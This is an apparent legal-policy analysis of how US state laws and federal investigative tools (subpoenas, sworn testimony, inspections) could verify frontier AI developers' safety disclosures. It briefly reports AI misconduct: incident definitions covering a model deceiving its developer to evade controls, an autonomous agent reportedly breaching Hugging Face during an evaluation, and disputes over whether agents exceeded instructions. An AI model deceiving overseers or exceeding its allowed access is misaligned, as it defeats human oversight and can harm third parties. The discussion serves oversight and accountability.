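# Inspection, subpoena and model-access powers for checking frontier AI disclosures

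## What frontier AI disclosures claim and who receives them

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law requiring these companies to publish documents about the dangers of their models and report serious incidents to a state office. None of the three states requires an official to approve a model. The laws instead rely on outsiders reading the developer's own account of its risks and precautions.

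Disclosures are of little use if they are false. The companies hold most of the evidence, in test logs, internal messages and the models themselves, so an agency's ability to check a disclosure depends on what the law lets it demand.

### The documents and their recipients

California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), came first and was the template for the New York and Illinois laws. New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* to bring it close to California's law. Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in gross revenue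 in the previous year.

All three laws also define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

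A large developer must first write a safety framework, a public document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework covers ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, the review that precedes a release, and the security of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). The developer sets the thresholds itself. It is then legally required to follow its framework, so a vague framework requires little of it. For example, Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI satisfies California's law with a framework that describes its practices only in cursory terms.

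The laws require every frontier developer to issue a report with each new or substantially modified model, listing basics such as its release date and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They do not have to publish the assessments themselves.

Then there are incident reports. A "critical safety incident" means one of four things:

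- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The report can be short, with a date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a plain statement of what happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. For other incidents, the deadline differs by state.

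| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
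| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California's starting date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives Illinois's starting date as 1 January 2027, but the act delays the framework and audit requirements by another year.

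Developers publish their frameworks and model reports on their websites for anyone to read. The state offices receive incident reports and, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risk from the developer's internal use of its models. New York and Illinois also require a registration statement with ownership details and contact names. Illinois officials will also receive a copy of the audit report, redacted by the developer.

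### What the three laws let officials check

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports it receives. The law does not authorize the office or the Attorney General to demand the records behind a report, enter a developer's premises or test a model. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must then keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator would want that text, but SB 53 does not name any official who may ask to see it.

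New York's original bill came closer to an explicit right of access. It let the Attorney General read the unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text has no such clause, nor any power of subpoena, entry or testing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) credits the Department of Financial Services with "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority". That is a fair description of its rulemaking authority. The new office may consider further reporting requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident or direct delivery of the frameworks, though these would only give it more of the developer's own account. Its enforcement authority is narrower. The office itself can impose only modest sanctions tied to registration,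 including $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file its statement or to correct false information in it. The larger penalties require a lawsuit by the Attorney General.

New York is at least hiring staff for the job. The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported the office's first full-time hire in September 2026. The Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The RAISE Act doesn't entitle the centre to model access, so it will presumably need the developer's consent to evaluate unreleased models.

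Illinois went furthest, requiring large developers to hire a private, independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes material deviations and assesses internal controls.

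The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains the framework and model-report duties and the ban on materially false statements. On paper, an auditor could therefore check whether a published claim about a model is true. But the auditor's right of access covers "materials", and the act does not mention running the model. An auditor could argue that the model is a necessary material, and a developer could argue that it is not. Incident reporting falls under section 15, which the audit does not cover. An auditor can check whether the company followed its framework's procedure for handling incidents, but has no mandate to find out whether it reported all of them.

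Illinois officials see the redacted audit report and have no stated right to the full one. The act exempts unredacted copies from public-records requests if the state comes to hold them, so the drafters evidently thought it might. Bullock is sceptical of the auditors too, because developers pay them and Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. He expects auditors to compete to demand the least of their clients. He bases this prediction on their incentives, as no audit has taken place yet.

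The points above cover only the three laws as written. An attorney general or a department may also hold general investigative powers under other state statutes, and each law leaves existing law in place. Those powers could matter a good deal, but lawmakers did not write them with AI models in mind.

### The federal gap

Congress has passed no frontier AI disclosure statute as of December 2026. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described states on 2 December as acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) shows sponsors of the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, still revising its terms in late November. A federal agency cannot fill the gap on its own, because the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies operate,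 permits investigative demands and inspections only where the law authorizes them. Without that authority, a company can decline an official's request for test logs. A federal disclosure statute would therefore have to grant each power that its administrator (the agency that receives the disclosures and answers for their accuracy) will need.

### Four sentences from an invented model report

Which powers those are depends on what the disclosures claim. Suppose a large developer publishes a report on a new model, and the report contains these four sentences:

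1. "We completed the safety review that our framework requires before we released the model."
2. "The model scored 41 percent on the Pathogen Laboratory Test, below our framework's threshold of 60 percent."
3. "The model cannot materially help a novice make a biological weapon."
4. "No reportable incident occurred this quarter."

The developer, test and numbers are fictional. An investigator would need different evidence to show each sentence false, even though the sentences look alike.

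Sentence 1 is a **process claim**, a statement that the developer followed a procedure. Dated records can refute it. If the deployment log has a release date of 10 March but the reviewers signed off on 14 March, the sentence is false, and an investigator can see this without understanding the model. If someone has backdated the sign-off, the investigator needs the document's edit history or a reviewer willing to talk. The claim is harder to judge if the review took place but consisted of one manager reading a slide. Whether the sentence is then false depends on how precisely the framework described the review, so a framework with little detail makes the claim harder to refute.

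Sentence 2 is a **result claim**, a statement that a particular test gave a particular result. The evidence for it is the raw output of the test run, the scoring method, and a record of which version of the model was tested. The sentence is false if the logs show 64 percent, or if the 41 percent came from an earlier version that the developer trained further before release. If the developer ran the test five times and published only the lowest score, the number is genuine but the sentence is misleading. Complete logs would reveal any of these problems unless someone had tampered with them, in which case the investigator would have to rerun the test.

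Sentence 3 is a **capability claim**, a statement about what the model can or cannot do beyond the tests the developer ran. It does not follow from sentence 2. A model may score 41 percent because it refused half the questions, and a user who gets past the refusals will find it more capable than the score suggests. Testers use the term elicitation for drawing out a model's full ability, which can involve better prompts, added software tools or further training.

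To show that sentence 3 is false, someone has to demonstrate that the model provides the help. One way is a controlled trial in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous laboratory work, some with the model and some without, and those with the model do substantially better. A convincing demonstration refutes the sentence, but a failed attempt doesn't prove it, since stronger elicitation might have succeeded.

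Company documents can also refute sentence 3, but only if somebody at the company has already found contrary evidence, such as an unpublished internal trial in which the model coached beginners through the work. If nobody ran such a trial, an investigator has no file to demand and needs access to the model to test the claim.

All three acts ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they excuse statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that tested sensibly but reached a wrong conclusion therefore does not break the law by publishing it.

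Sentence 4 is a **completeness claim**, meaning a claim that the developer has left out nothing reportable. None of the three laws requires a developer to put this claim in writing. A developer makes it by filing no incident report, and the state office has to decide what the lack of a report means. A single unreported incident would disprove the claim, but an investigator does not know in advance where to look for one. The evidence might be in a monitoring log, a security team's ticket, an employee's memory or an outside victim's complaint. California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks if they report violations to the state, but New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. All three states must let members of the public report incidents.

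Sentence 4 also depends heavily on the meaning of "reportable". The state definitions rely largely on actual harm, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts them with a broader federal draft. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Such an event is not obviously reportable under the state definitions. Unless it injured someone or did catastrophic damage, it would count only if the agent had deceived OpenAI itself to get around its controls, outside a test designed to elicit that, and the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore write sentence 4 truthfully after a quarter that included such an event.

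### Verification, enforcement and permission to release

Verification means that someone other than the developer obtains evidence about whether a disclosure is true. Enforcement follows the discovery of a breach, and under the three state laws it mostly means a civil suit for penalties. The states have provided more enforcement than verification. An attorney general who sues can use court procedures to obtain documents, but needs some factual basis before suing, and the documents on a developer's website are unlikely to provide it.

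The power to verify a developer's disclosures is separate from the power to approve a model's release. Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until an official agrees. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A legislature could add strong verification powers to such a law without creating a licensing system. A regulator might then establish that a statement in a disclosure is false and publish the finding, but have no authority to delay the model's release.

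Under the New York and Illinois registration rules, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement on file. This resembles licensing, but the statement covers identity, ownership and contacts, and neither act makes a model's safety a condition of filing it. The federal government came nearer to licensing on 12 June 2026, when it used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw public access altogether, and he calls the result a de facto licensing regime. Congress had not designed the export-control power for frontier AI, and the administration still had no statute under which to check a developer's safety report.

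## Document demands, subpoenas and sworn interviews

An official who doubts a safety report usually starts by asking for the files behind it. US agencies demand information in four ways, which differ in what a company must produce and what happens if it refuses.

### Four kinds of demand

A **routine information request** is a letter that asks a company questions. Officials need no special statute to send one, and the company may ignore it. Some companies cooperate anyway. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that studied major hacks, had no subpoena power, but Microsoft cooperated with its review of how intruders had read US officials' email on Microsoft's servers, presumably in part because the government is a large customer. The board published a detailed and unflattering account of the hack in 2024.

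State officials have also written to AI companies. In an August 2026 multistate letter about the Hugging Face breach, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) told OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. Such a letter puts a company on notice but does not by itself oblige it to open its logs.

A **special report order** requires a company to write new answers to an agency's questions. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, to send companies such orders about their business and to require answers under oath. The FTC doesn't have to suspect anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 it voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their AI investments and partnerships. The questions covered the agreements, the reasons for them,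 and decisions about product releases. The agency described the orders as "compulsory", according to *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups* (O'Brien, 2024). The companies had 45 days to answer, and FTC staff published their findings a year later.

Agencies use **civil investigative demands** to investigate possible violations before anyone has sued. The FTC can use one to obtain existing documents, written answers and oral testimony. The demand must describe the conduct under investigation and cite the law that the conduct may have broken. A commissioner must sign it, under a resolution that the Commission has passed.

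An **administrative subpoena**, the older and more general tool, is an agency's own order to produce existing records or to appear and testify. The Justice Department counted about 335 separate statutory grants of this power in 2002. Journalists often call civil investigative demands "subpoenas" too, and the difference matters little in court because judges apply nearly the same test to both.

No judge has to approve any of these demands in advance. The courts come in only if the company refuses.

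### A subpoena from service to contempt

The invented model report from earlier lists a score of 41 percent on the Pathogen Laboratory Test. In this hypothetical, Congress has given a federal administrator subpoena power, and the administrator wants the logs behind that score.

To establish authority, the administrator's lawyers first need to identify a statute that grants the power and covers the subject, and to confirm that the agency has delegated that power to the official who signs the demand. A mistake on either point gives the developer its best argument if it later challenges the demand.

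The next step is **service**, the formal delivery of the demand, which sets a date for compliance. By this point, the developer must stop any routine deletion of the records in question. Anyone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years.

The recipient and the agency then negotiate. FTC rules require them to meet early on, and they mostly argue about scope: whose mailboxes the company will search, for which dates, and with which search terms. A developer might offer the final test results and a summary of the scoring method, but the administrator should insist on every run of the test, because the original report may itself have been a selective summary. The two sides usually agree that the company will produce records in batches, starting with the most important.

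If talks fail, the developer can file a **petition to quash**, which asks for the demand to be withdrawn or narrowed. At the FTC, the petition goes to the Commission itself, normally within 20 days after the demand is served. The FTC publishes these petitions, so a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet has a reason not to file one.

Under most statutes, a company that still refuses faces no immediate punishment. The agency has to ask a federal district judge to order compliance, a step called **court enforcement**. These cases are meant to be quick. The judge usually decides on written arguments, without a trial, and the company rarely gets to question agency staff about why they want the documents.

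Defiance can become **contempt** of court only after the judge orders compliance. The judge can then impose fines that grow daily, or jail an individual until he complies. An agency generally cannot impose these penalties itself, as the Supreme Court suggested in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Brimson* in 1894, and agencies have depended on judges to impose them ever since.

### Why agencies usually win, and how long it takes

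The modern law begins with *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). The federal official who administered the minimum wage law had demanded records from newspaper publishers to see whether they were obeying it. The publishers objected that he had no probable cause to suspect them and had not shown that the law covered them. The Court rejected both objections, holding that an agency may demand relevant records in an investigation that Congress has authorized, and may use them to find out whether the law applies. A developer that claims to fall just below the computing threshold would therefore have trouble refusing to hand over records of how much computing it used.

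The Court also distinguished a demand for documents from a physical search. A company can contest a subpoena before handing anything over, so the agency has to meet a lower constitutional standard than officials who want to enter without a warrant.

*United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) set the test courts still use, and its facts are unusually close to the problem of AI disclosures. The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop illegal trade practices, and the producers filed reports saying they had complied. The FTC had no evidence that these reports were false, but it ordered more detailed ones, and the companies refused.

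The Court sided with the FTC, holding that a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry. Justice Jackson wrote that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is violating the law. An administrator with subpoena power could therefore check a safety report without first finding something wrong with it, a power ordinary litigants don't have.

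In the invented case, a demand for "all logs of the Pathogen Laboratory Test from 1 January to 10 March" would pass easily, but one for "everything about safety" might not. A company can also argue that a demand is too burdensome, but courts generally want proof that compliance would seriously disrupt its business, which is hard for a company with billions in revenue to show. Trade-secret objections rarely defeat a demand, but they tend to lead to confidentiality terms.

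Courts do sometimes block agency demands. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after preliminarily finding that the agency was probably retaliating against the group for its journalism. A developer that had publicly criticized the government could try the same argument, though it would need evidence of a retaliatory motive.

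In *McLane Co. v. EEOC* (2017), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) was investigating whether a distributor's strength test discriminated against women, and it wanted contact details for the workers who had taken the test. The Supreme Court held that appeals courts should defer to the district judge's decision on a subpoena unless the judge abused his discretion. This makes the district judge's ruling hard to overturn, which usually helps the agency because it usually wins in district court.

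The same case shows how slow the process can be. The district judge refused to give the agency the contact details in 2012. An appeals court reversed him in 2015, the Supreme Court sent the case back in 2017, and the appeals court then ruled for the agency again under the more deferential standard. Few fights last this long, and most companies negotiate. But a few weeks of talks, a petition, a court hearing and an appeal can easily take most of a year. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol by late July. A developer that challenged a subpoena and lost could still delay its answer until the model was obsolete.

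### Questioning people under oath

Documents only record what somebody wrote down. If a manager approved a release after reading a single slide, the file may contain only his signature, so the administrator has to ask him what he did.

If a statute authorizes it, an agency can order a witness to appear, swear an oath and answer questions before a stenographer. A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something material commits perjury. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction can face up to five years in prison, even if the statement was unsworn and made in an informal interview.

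The same statute covers written statements, so it would apply to a disclosure that a developer files with a federal administrator. Whether it covers a report that the developer only posts on its website is less clear. Congress could settle the question by requiring developers to file their reports with the agency. The statute doesn't punish honest mistakes, and it ordinarily doesn't cover lies told to a state office such as California's.

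Witnesses have several protections, including the right under the Administrative Procedure Act to bring a lawyer when a federal agency compels them to appear. The employer often supplies that lawyer, and an engineer may be reluctant to criticize a release decision in front of the company's lawyer. She can hire her own, but that costs money and draws attention.

**Attorney-client privilege** protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to employees' answers in an internal investigation run by the company's lawyers. The privilege does not protect the underlying facts. If a developer's lawyers interview staff after an incident, the company can withhold the interview notes but not the server logs, and the agency can ask the same staff the same questions. Still, a developer that runs every safety review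 through its legal department can slow an investigation a lot.

The **privilege against self-incrimination** belongs to individuals. A researcher who may have committed a crime by falsifying a test result can decline to answer questions about it. The agency can then seek the Attorney General's approval to grant immunity, which bars prosecutors from using the compelled testimony against her. A corporation has no such privilege under *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), even the employee who keeps the company's records must hand them over when the contents incriminate him. An AI company therefore can't withhold its test logs on the ground that they would show it broke the law.

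### Knowing what to ask for

A specific demand is more likely to pass the Morton Salt test, but outsiders seldom know what a company's files are called. An employee can tell the administrator, for example, that a second team ran the evaluation on 3 March, that the score was 64 percent, and that the results are in a particular folder. The administrator can then write a demand that the developer will find hard to narrow in negotiation, and can tell when something is missing from the reply.

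The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 covers reports to a federal authority and warnings of a specific and substantial danger, but only for staff who work on assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. An accountant who notices that the company cancelled its contract with an outside tester would have to rely on general whistleblower law. Federal trade-secret law also protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to an official solely to report a suspected violation.

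SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and to send monthly updates to the person who made each report. Any investigator would naturally demand the channel's records early, since they list the problems that the company's safety staff thought serious.

### The Defense Production Act episode

The federal government has tried once to compel reports from frontier developers, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute for managing industry in the interest of national defense. Section 705 lets the President require reports, issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony, and inspect records and premises in administering the act. Anyone who willfully refuses to comply can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year.

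In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 invoked the Defense Production Act and told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful models. The threshold was 10^26 operations, which the states later adopted. Companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their adversarial safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. By January 2024 the White House was saying it had used the act to compel developers to report their safety test results.

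In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to notify it every quarter if they had trained such a model or planned to do so in the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. Companies would have supplied the answers themselves, and the proposal set out no routine for comparing them with the underlying logs.

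Critics of the order argued that Congress meant the act for defense supply, not for supervising commercial software. No court ruled on that argument. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule. Most of the act, including section 705, expires unless Congress keeps extending it.

For about a year, the executive branch could claim a statute with almost every investigative power an administrator would want. It used the statute only to collect more self-reports, and a president ended even that with a single signature. If Congress granted a power specifically for checking AI disclosures, the next president would find it much harder to discard, but could still decline to use it.

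### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

The FTC has since used compulsory orders on frontier developers over safety incidents. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents involving their AI agents. At that point the agency expected to send demands in the coming weeks.

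The FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that an agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas. Outside organizations were due to receive demands later. Those demands could help with verification, because an outside evaluator may hold its own copies of test results and correspondence, which the FTC could compare with the developer's.

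On 26 October the agency moved on to testimony. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that Anthropic executives had received demands to testify, and the spokesperson said that unnamed individuals at other AI companies had too. The news came on the day that Anthropic's share offering documents became public. In them, the company warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. By early November, the FTC had given no date for the testimony and announced no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). OpenAI has said that it will cooperate constructively.

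FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that reviews of the records showed the AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, Infobae reported. This is disputed, and whether an agent exceeded its instructions bears directly on whether its developer lost control of it. An agency with the complete instructions and transcripts could settle the question for a particular incident without relying on anyone's summary.

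The FTC's inquiry, though, is limited to unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers. Requesting marketing materials fits that purpose, because investigators can compare a company's advertising with its incident files. A false statement about biological weapons in a model report fits less well, because the FTC would have to connect it to consumers' choices or injuries. The FTC also chooses when to investigate, and no one has assigned it to check each new report.

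Ferguson also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that all AI companies must immediately notify the government of incidents. That instruction is legally binding only if a statute backs it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute from February 2026 shows what these powers could add under the existing state laws. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity capability, its first launch to get that rating. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists several safeguards for models at this level, including protection against misalignment, which it requires for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

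The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without this safeguard and so violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quoted OpenAI as saying it was "confident in our compliance". The company said the safeguard applies only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

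The wording favours the Midas Project, though not overwhelmingly. The framework's list of safeguards for "High" models includes protection against misalignment and does not mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the neighbouring column, which explains the risk the safeguards are meant to address. It is reasonable to read the safeguard in light of the risk, but a reader looking up what OpenAI had promised would probably have missed the condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that predates the dispute, gave much the same reading as the Midas Project. It listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a "High" cybersecurity rating, qualified with "probably".

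OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report published with the model, calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says OpenAI will clarify it. It also says that OpenAI monitors internal use only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that internal deployment risks would require. If the Midas Project's reading of the framework is correct, OpenAI has come close to admitting a breach. Under OpenAI's reading, the case depends on the model's autonomy, which the card says the company has no robust tests for and assesses using substitutes.

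The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group raised the matter again after the Hugging Face breach in July. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quoted its founder, Tyler Johnston, arguing that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy. He may be right, but those were later models, and their behaviour in July is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

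Gallagher writes in the Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model ships. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. If it did investigate, it would not have to rely on SB 53, because California's Government Code allows the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, to issue subpoenas on matters within their jurisdiction.

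An investigator would first have to establish which document OpenAI is legally bound to follow. Nolan described the commitments in February as legally binding, but in July Nolan called the framework voluntary. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate and thinner document to satisfy SB 53, so the question is a real one. The remaining questions call for records and interviews like these:

| Question | Records to demand | People to interview |
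|---|---|---|
| Which framework applied? | The document OpenAI designated under SB 53, with dates and all versions | The compliance lead |
| What did the safeguard requirement mean? | Drafts of the table and comments on them; earlier decisions that applied it; the first message that called it ambiguous | The people who drafted it |
| Was internal deployment "large-scale"? | Usage logs showing when staff began using the model, how many used it and for what | Engineering managers |
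| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | Raw results of every relevant test, including unpublished ones; written expert judgments and any dissent | Evaluators and their supervisors |
| Which safeguards were running? | The unpublished safeguards report; monitoring settings and alerts | The monitoring and security teams |
| Who approved the decision? | The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, leadership's response, and the board committee's minutes | Members of each body |

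OpenAI's procedures should have produced many of these records. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews written reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before it advises leadership on deployment. OpenAI also mentions an internal safeguards report for GPT-5.3-Codex that contains details the company withheld from the public.

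The dates of the documents might matter most. If a message from January showed that staff thought the safeguard was required and that a manager asked them to find another reading, OpenAI would struggle to call its position a good-faith interpretation. The allegation would lose much of its force if drafts from 2025 showed that the writers had always meant to include the autonomy condition. The company's lawyers may well have advised on the wording, in which case some of the most useful messages would be privileged.

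### Which claims this power can check

Most of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerns **process claims**, which subpoenas and sworn interviews are well suited to checking. Records show who decided what and when, and the people involved can explain under oath what the records mean. Drafts and testimony can also show whether the company held its stated interpretation of the framework before it had to defend its conduct, though a subpoena can't make a vague framework more precise.

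**Result claims** are almost as easy to check if the developer kept complete logs, though an investigator will probably need technical staff to recalculate a score and confirm which model version produced it.

Subpoenas are particularly useful for checking **completeness claims**, which the state laws let a developer make by staying silent. A company that answers an FTC civil investigative demand for documents must certify under oath that it has produced everything the demand covers. An administrator with a similar power could demand every security ticket and internal report about loss of control in a given quarter, then ask the head of security under oath whether she knows of any others. She might not know of every incident, and some may have left no record that anyone recognized, but hiding a known incident would require lying under oath.

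**Capability claims** are the hardest to check with these powers. An investigator could learn everything OpenAI's staff believed about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy and still not know whether they were right, because the company itself had only substitutes for a proper test. An agency can use a special report order to make a company answer questions in writing, but probably not to make it run a new experiment.

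## On-site inspection and the warrant requirement

In an inspection, officials enter a company's premises or computer systems to observe its operations, question staff and copy records. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a typical grant of this power, lets federal inspectors enter a workplace at reasonable times, examine its conditions and equipment, and question any employer or employee in private.

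A company that receives a subpoena has weeks to prepare its answer, but an inspector who arrives unannounced sees its systems as they normally run. She can also check whether a safeguard works. If company policy requires two people to approve every copy of a model's weights, for example, she can ask an engineer to try making a copy alone. She can also question him informally, and his answers will probably be franker than a written response edited by the legal department.

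Inspectors also come across records that they would not have known to request, but the law limits their power to read them. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the Labor Department's view that its inspectors could read, without a warrant, any record directly related to an inspection. An inspector who notices an unexpected folder of test results may therefore have to leave it closed, but she can then identify it in a subpoena.

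### The warrant cases, 1967 to 2015

The stricter standard for physical entry comes from the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The modern rules start with *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). San Francisco had prosecuted a tenant for refusing three times in November 1963 to let housing inspectors into his rooms without a warrant, and the Supreme Court held that he had a right to insist on one.

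The tenant also argued that no judge should issue a warrant without evidence that his rooms broke the housing code, but the Court disagreed. Police who want a criminal search warrant must show probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime in a particular place, but a housing inspector only has to show that the city has reasonable standards for choosing which buildings to inspect, such as the time since the last visit. The Court reasoned that many hazards, such as faulty wiring, are invisible from the street, and that only routine inspection was likely to find them. A warrant issued on this lower standard is called an **administrative warrant**.

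On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Court applied the warrant rule to business premises. Seattle had convicted the owner of a locked warehouse for refusing to let a fire inspector in. The Court reasoned that a company can challenge a subpoena before it faces any penalty, and saw no reason to give it less protection when an official seeks to enter its premises. The Court did not decide whether an agency could get the warrant before its first visit, but acknowledged that surprise may be crucial to inspecting a business.

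*Barlow's* extended these rules to federal workplace inspections. In September 1975, an inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. He told the owner that nobody had complained and that the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused to let him in, and the government took more than three months to get a court order, which the owner also defied. The Supreme Court ruled for the owner, five to three. It said the agency could get a warrant by showing that it had picked the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria, and could apply *ex parte* (without telling the company) to keep the advantage of surprise.

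An exception exists for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect little privacy from government inspectors. The Court applied it to junkyards that dismantle cars in *New York v. Burger* (1987), after police without a warrant found stolen vehicles in a Brooklyn yard. Even in such an industry, a warrantless inspection must meet three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
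2. Warrantless inspections are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute does the job of a warrant, by telling owners that regular inspections will occur and by limiting their time, place and scope.

The Court narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck the requirement down by five votes to four because owners could not take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment. The majority rejected the city's argument that hotels were closely regulated. It said that the Court had recognized only four such industries in 45 years (liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards) and that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a "clear and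 significant risk to the public welfare".

### Whether frontier AI development is closely regulated

If frontier AI development belongs on that list, Congress could let inspectors enter without a warrant and make it an offence to keep them out. No court has decided the question.

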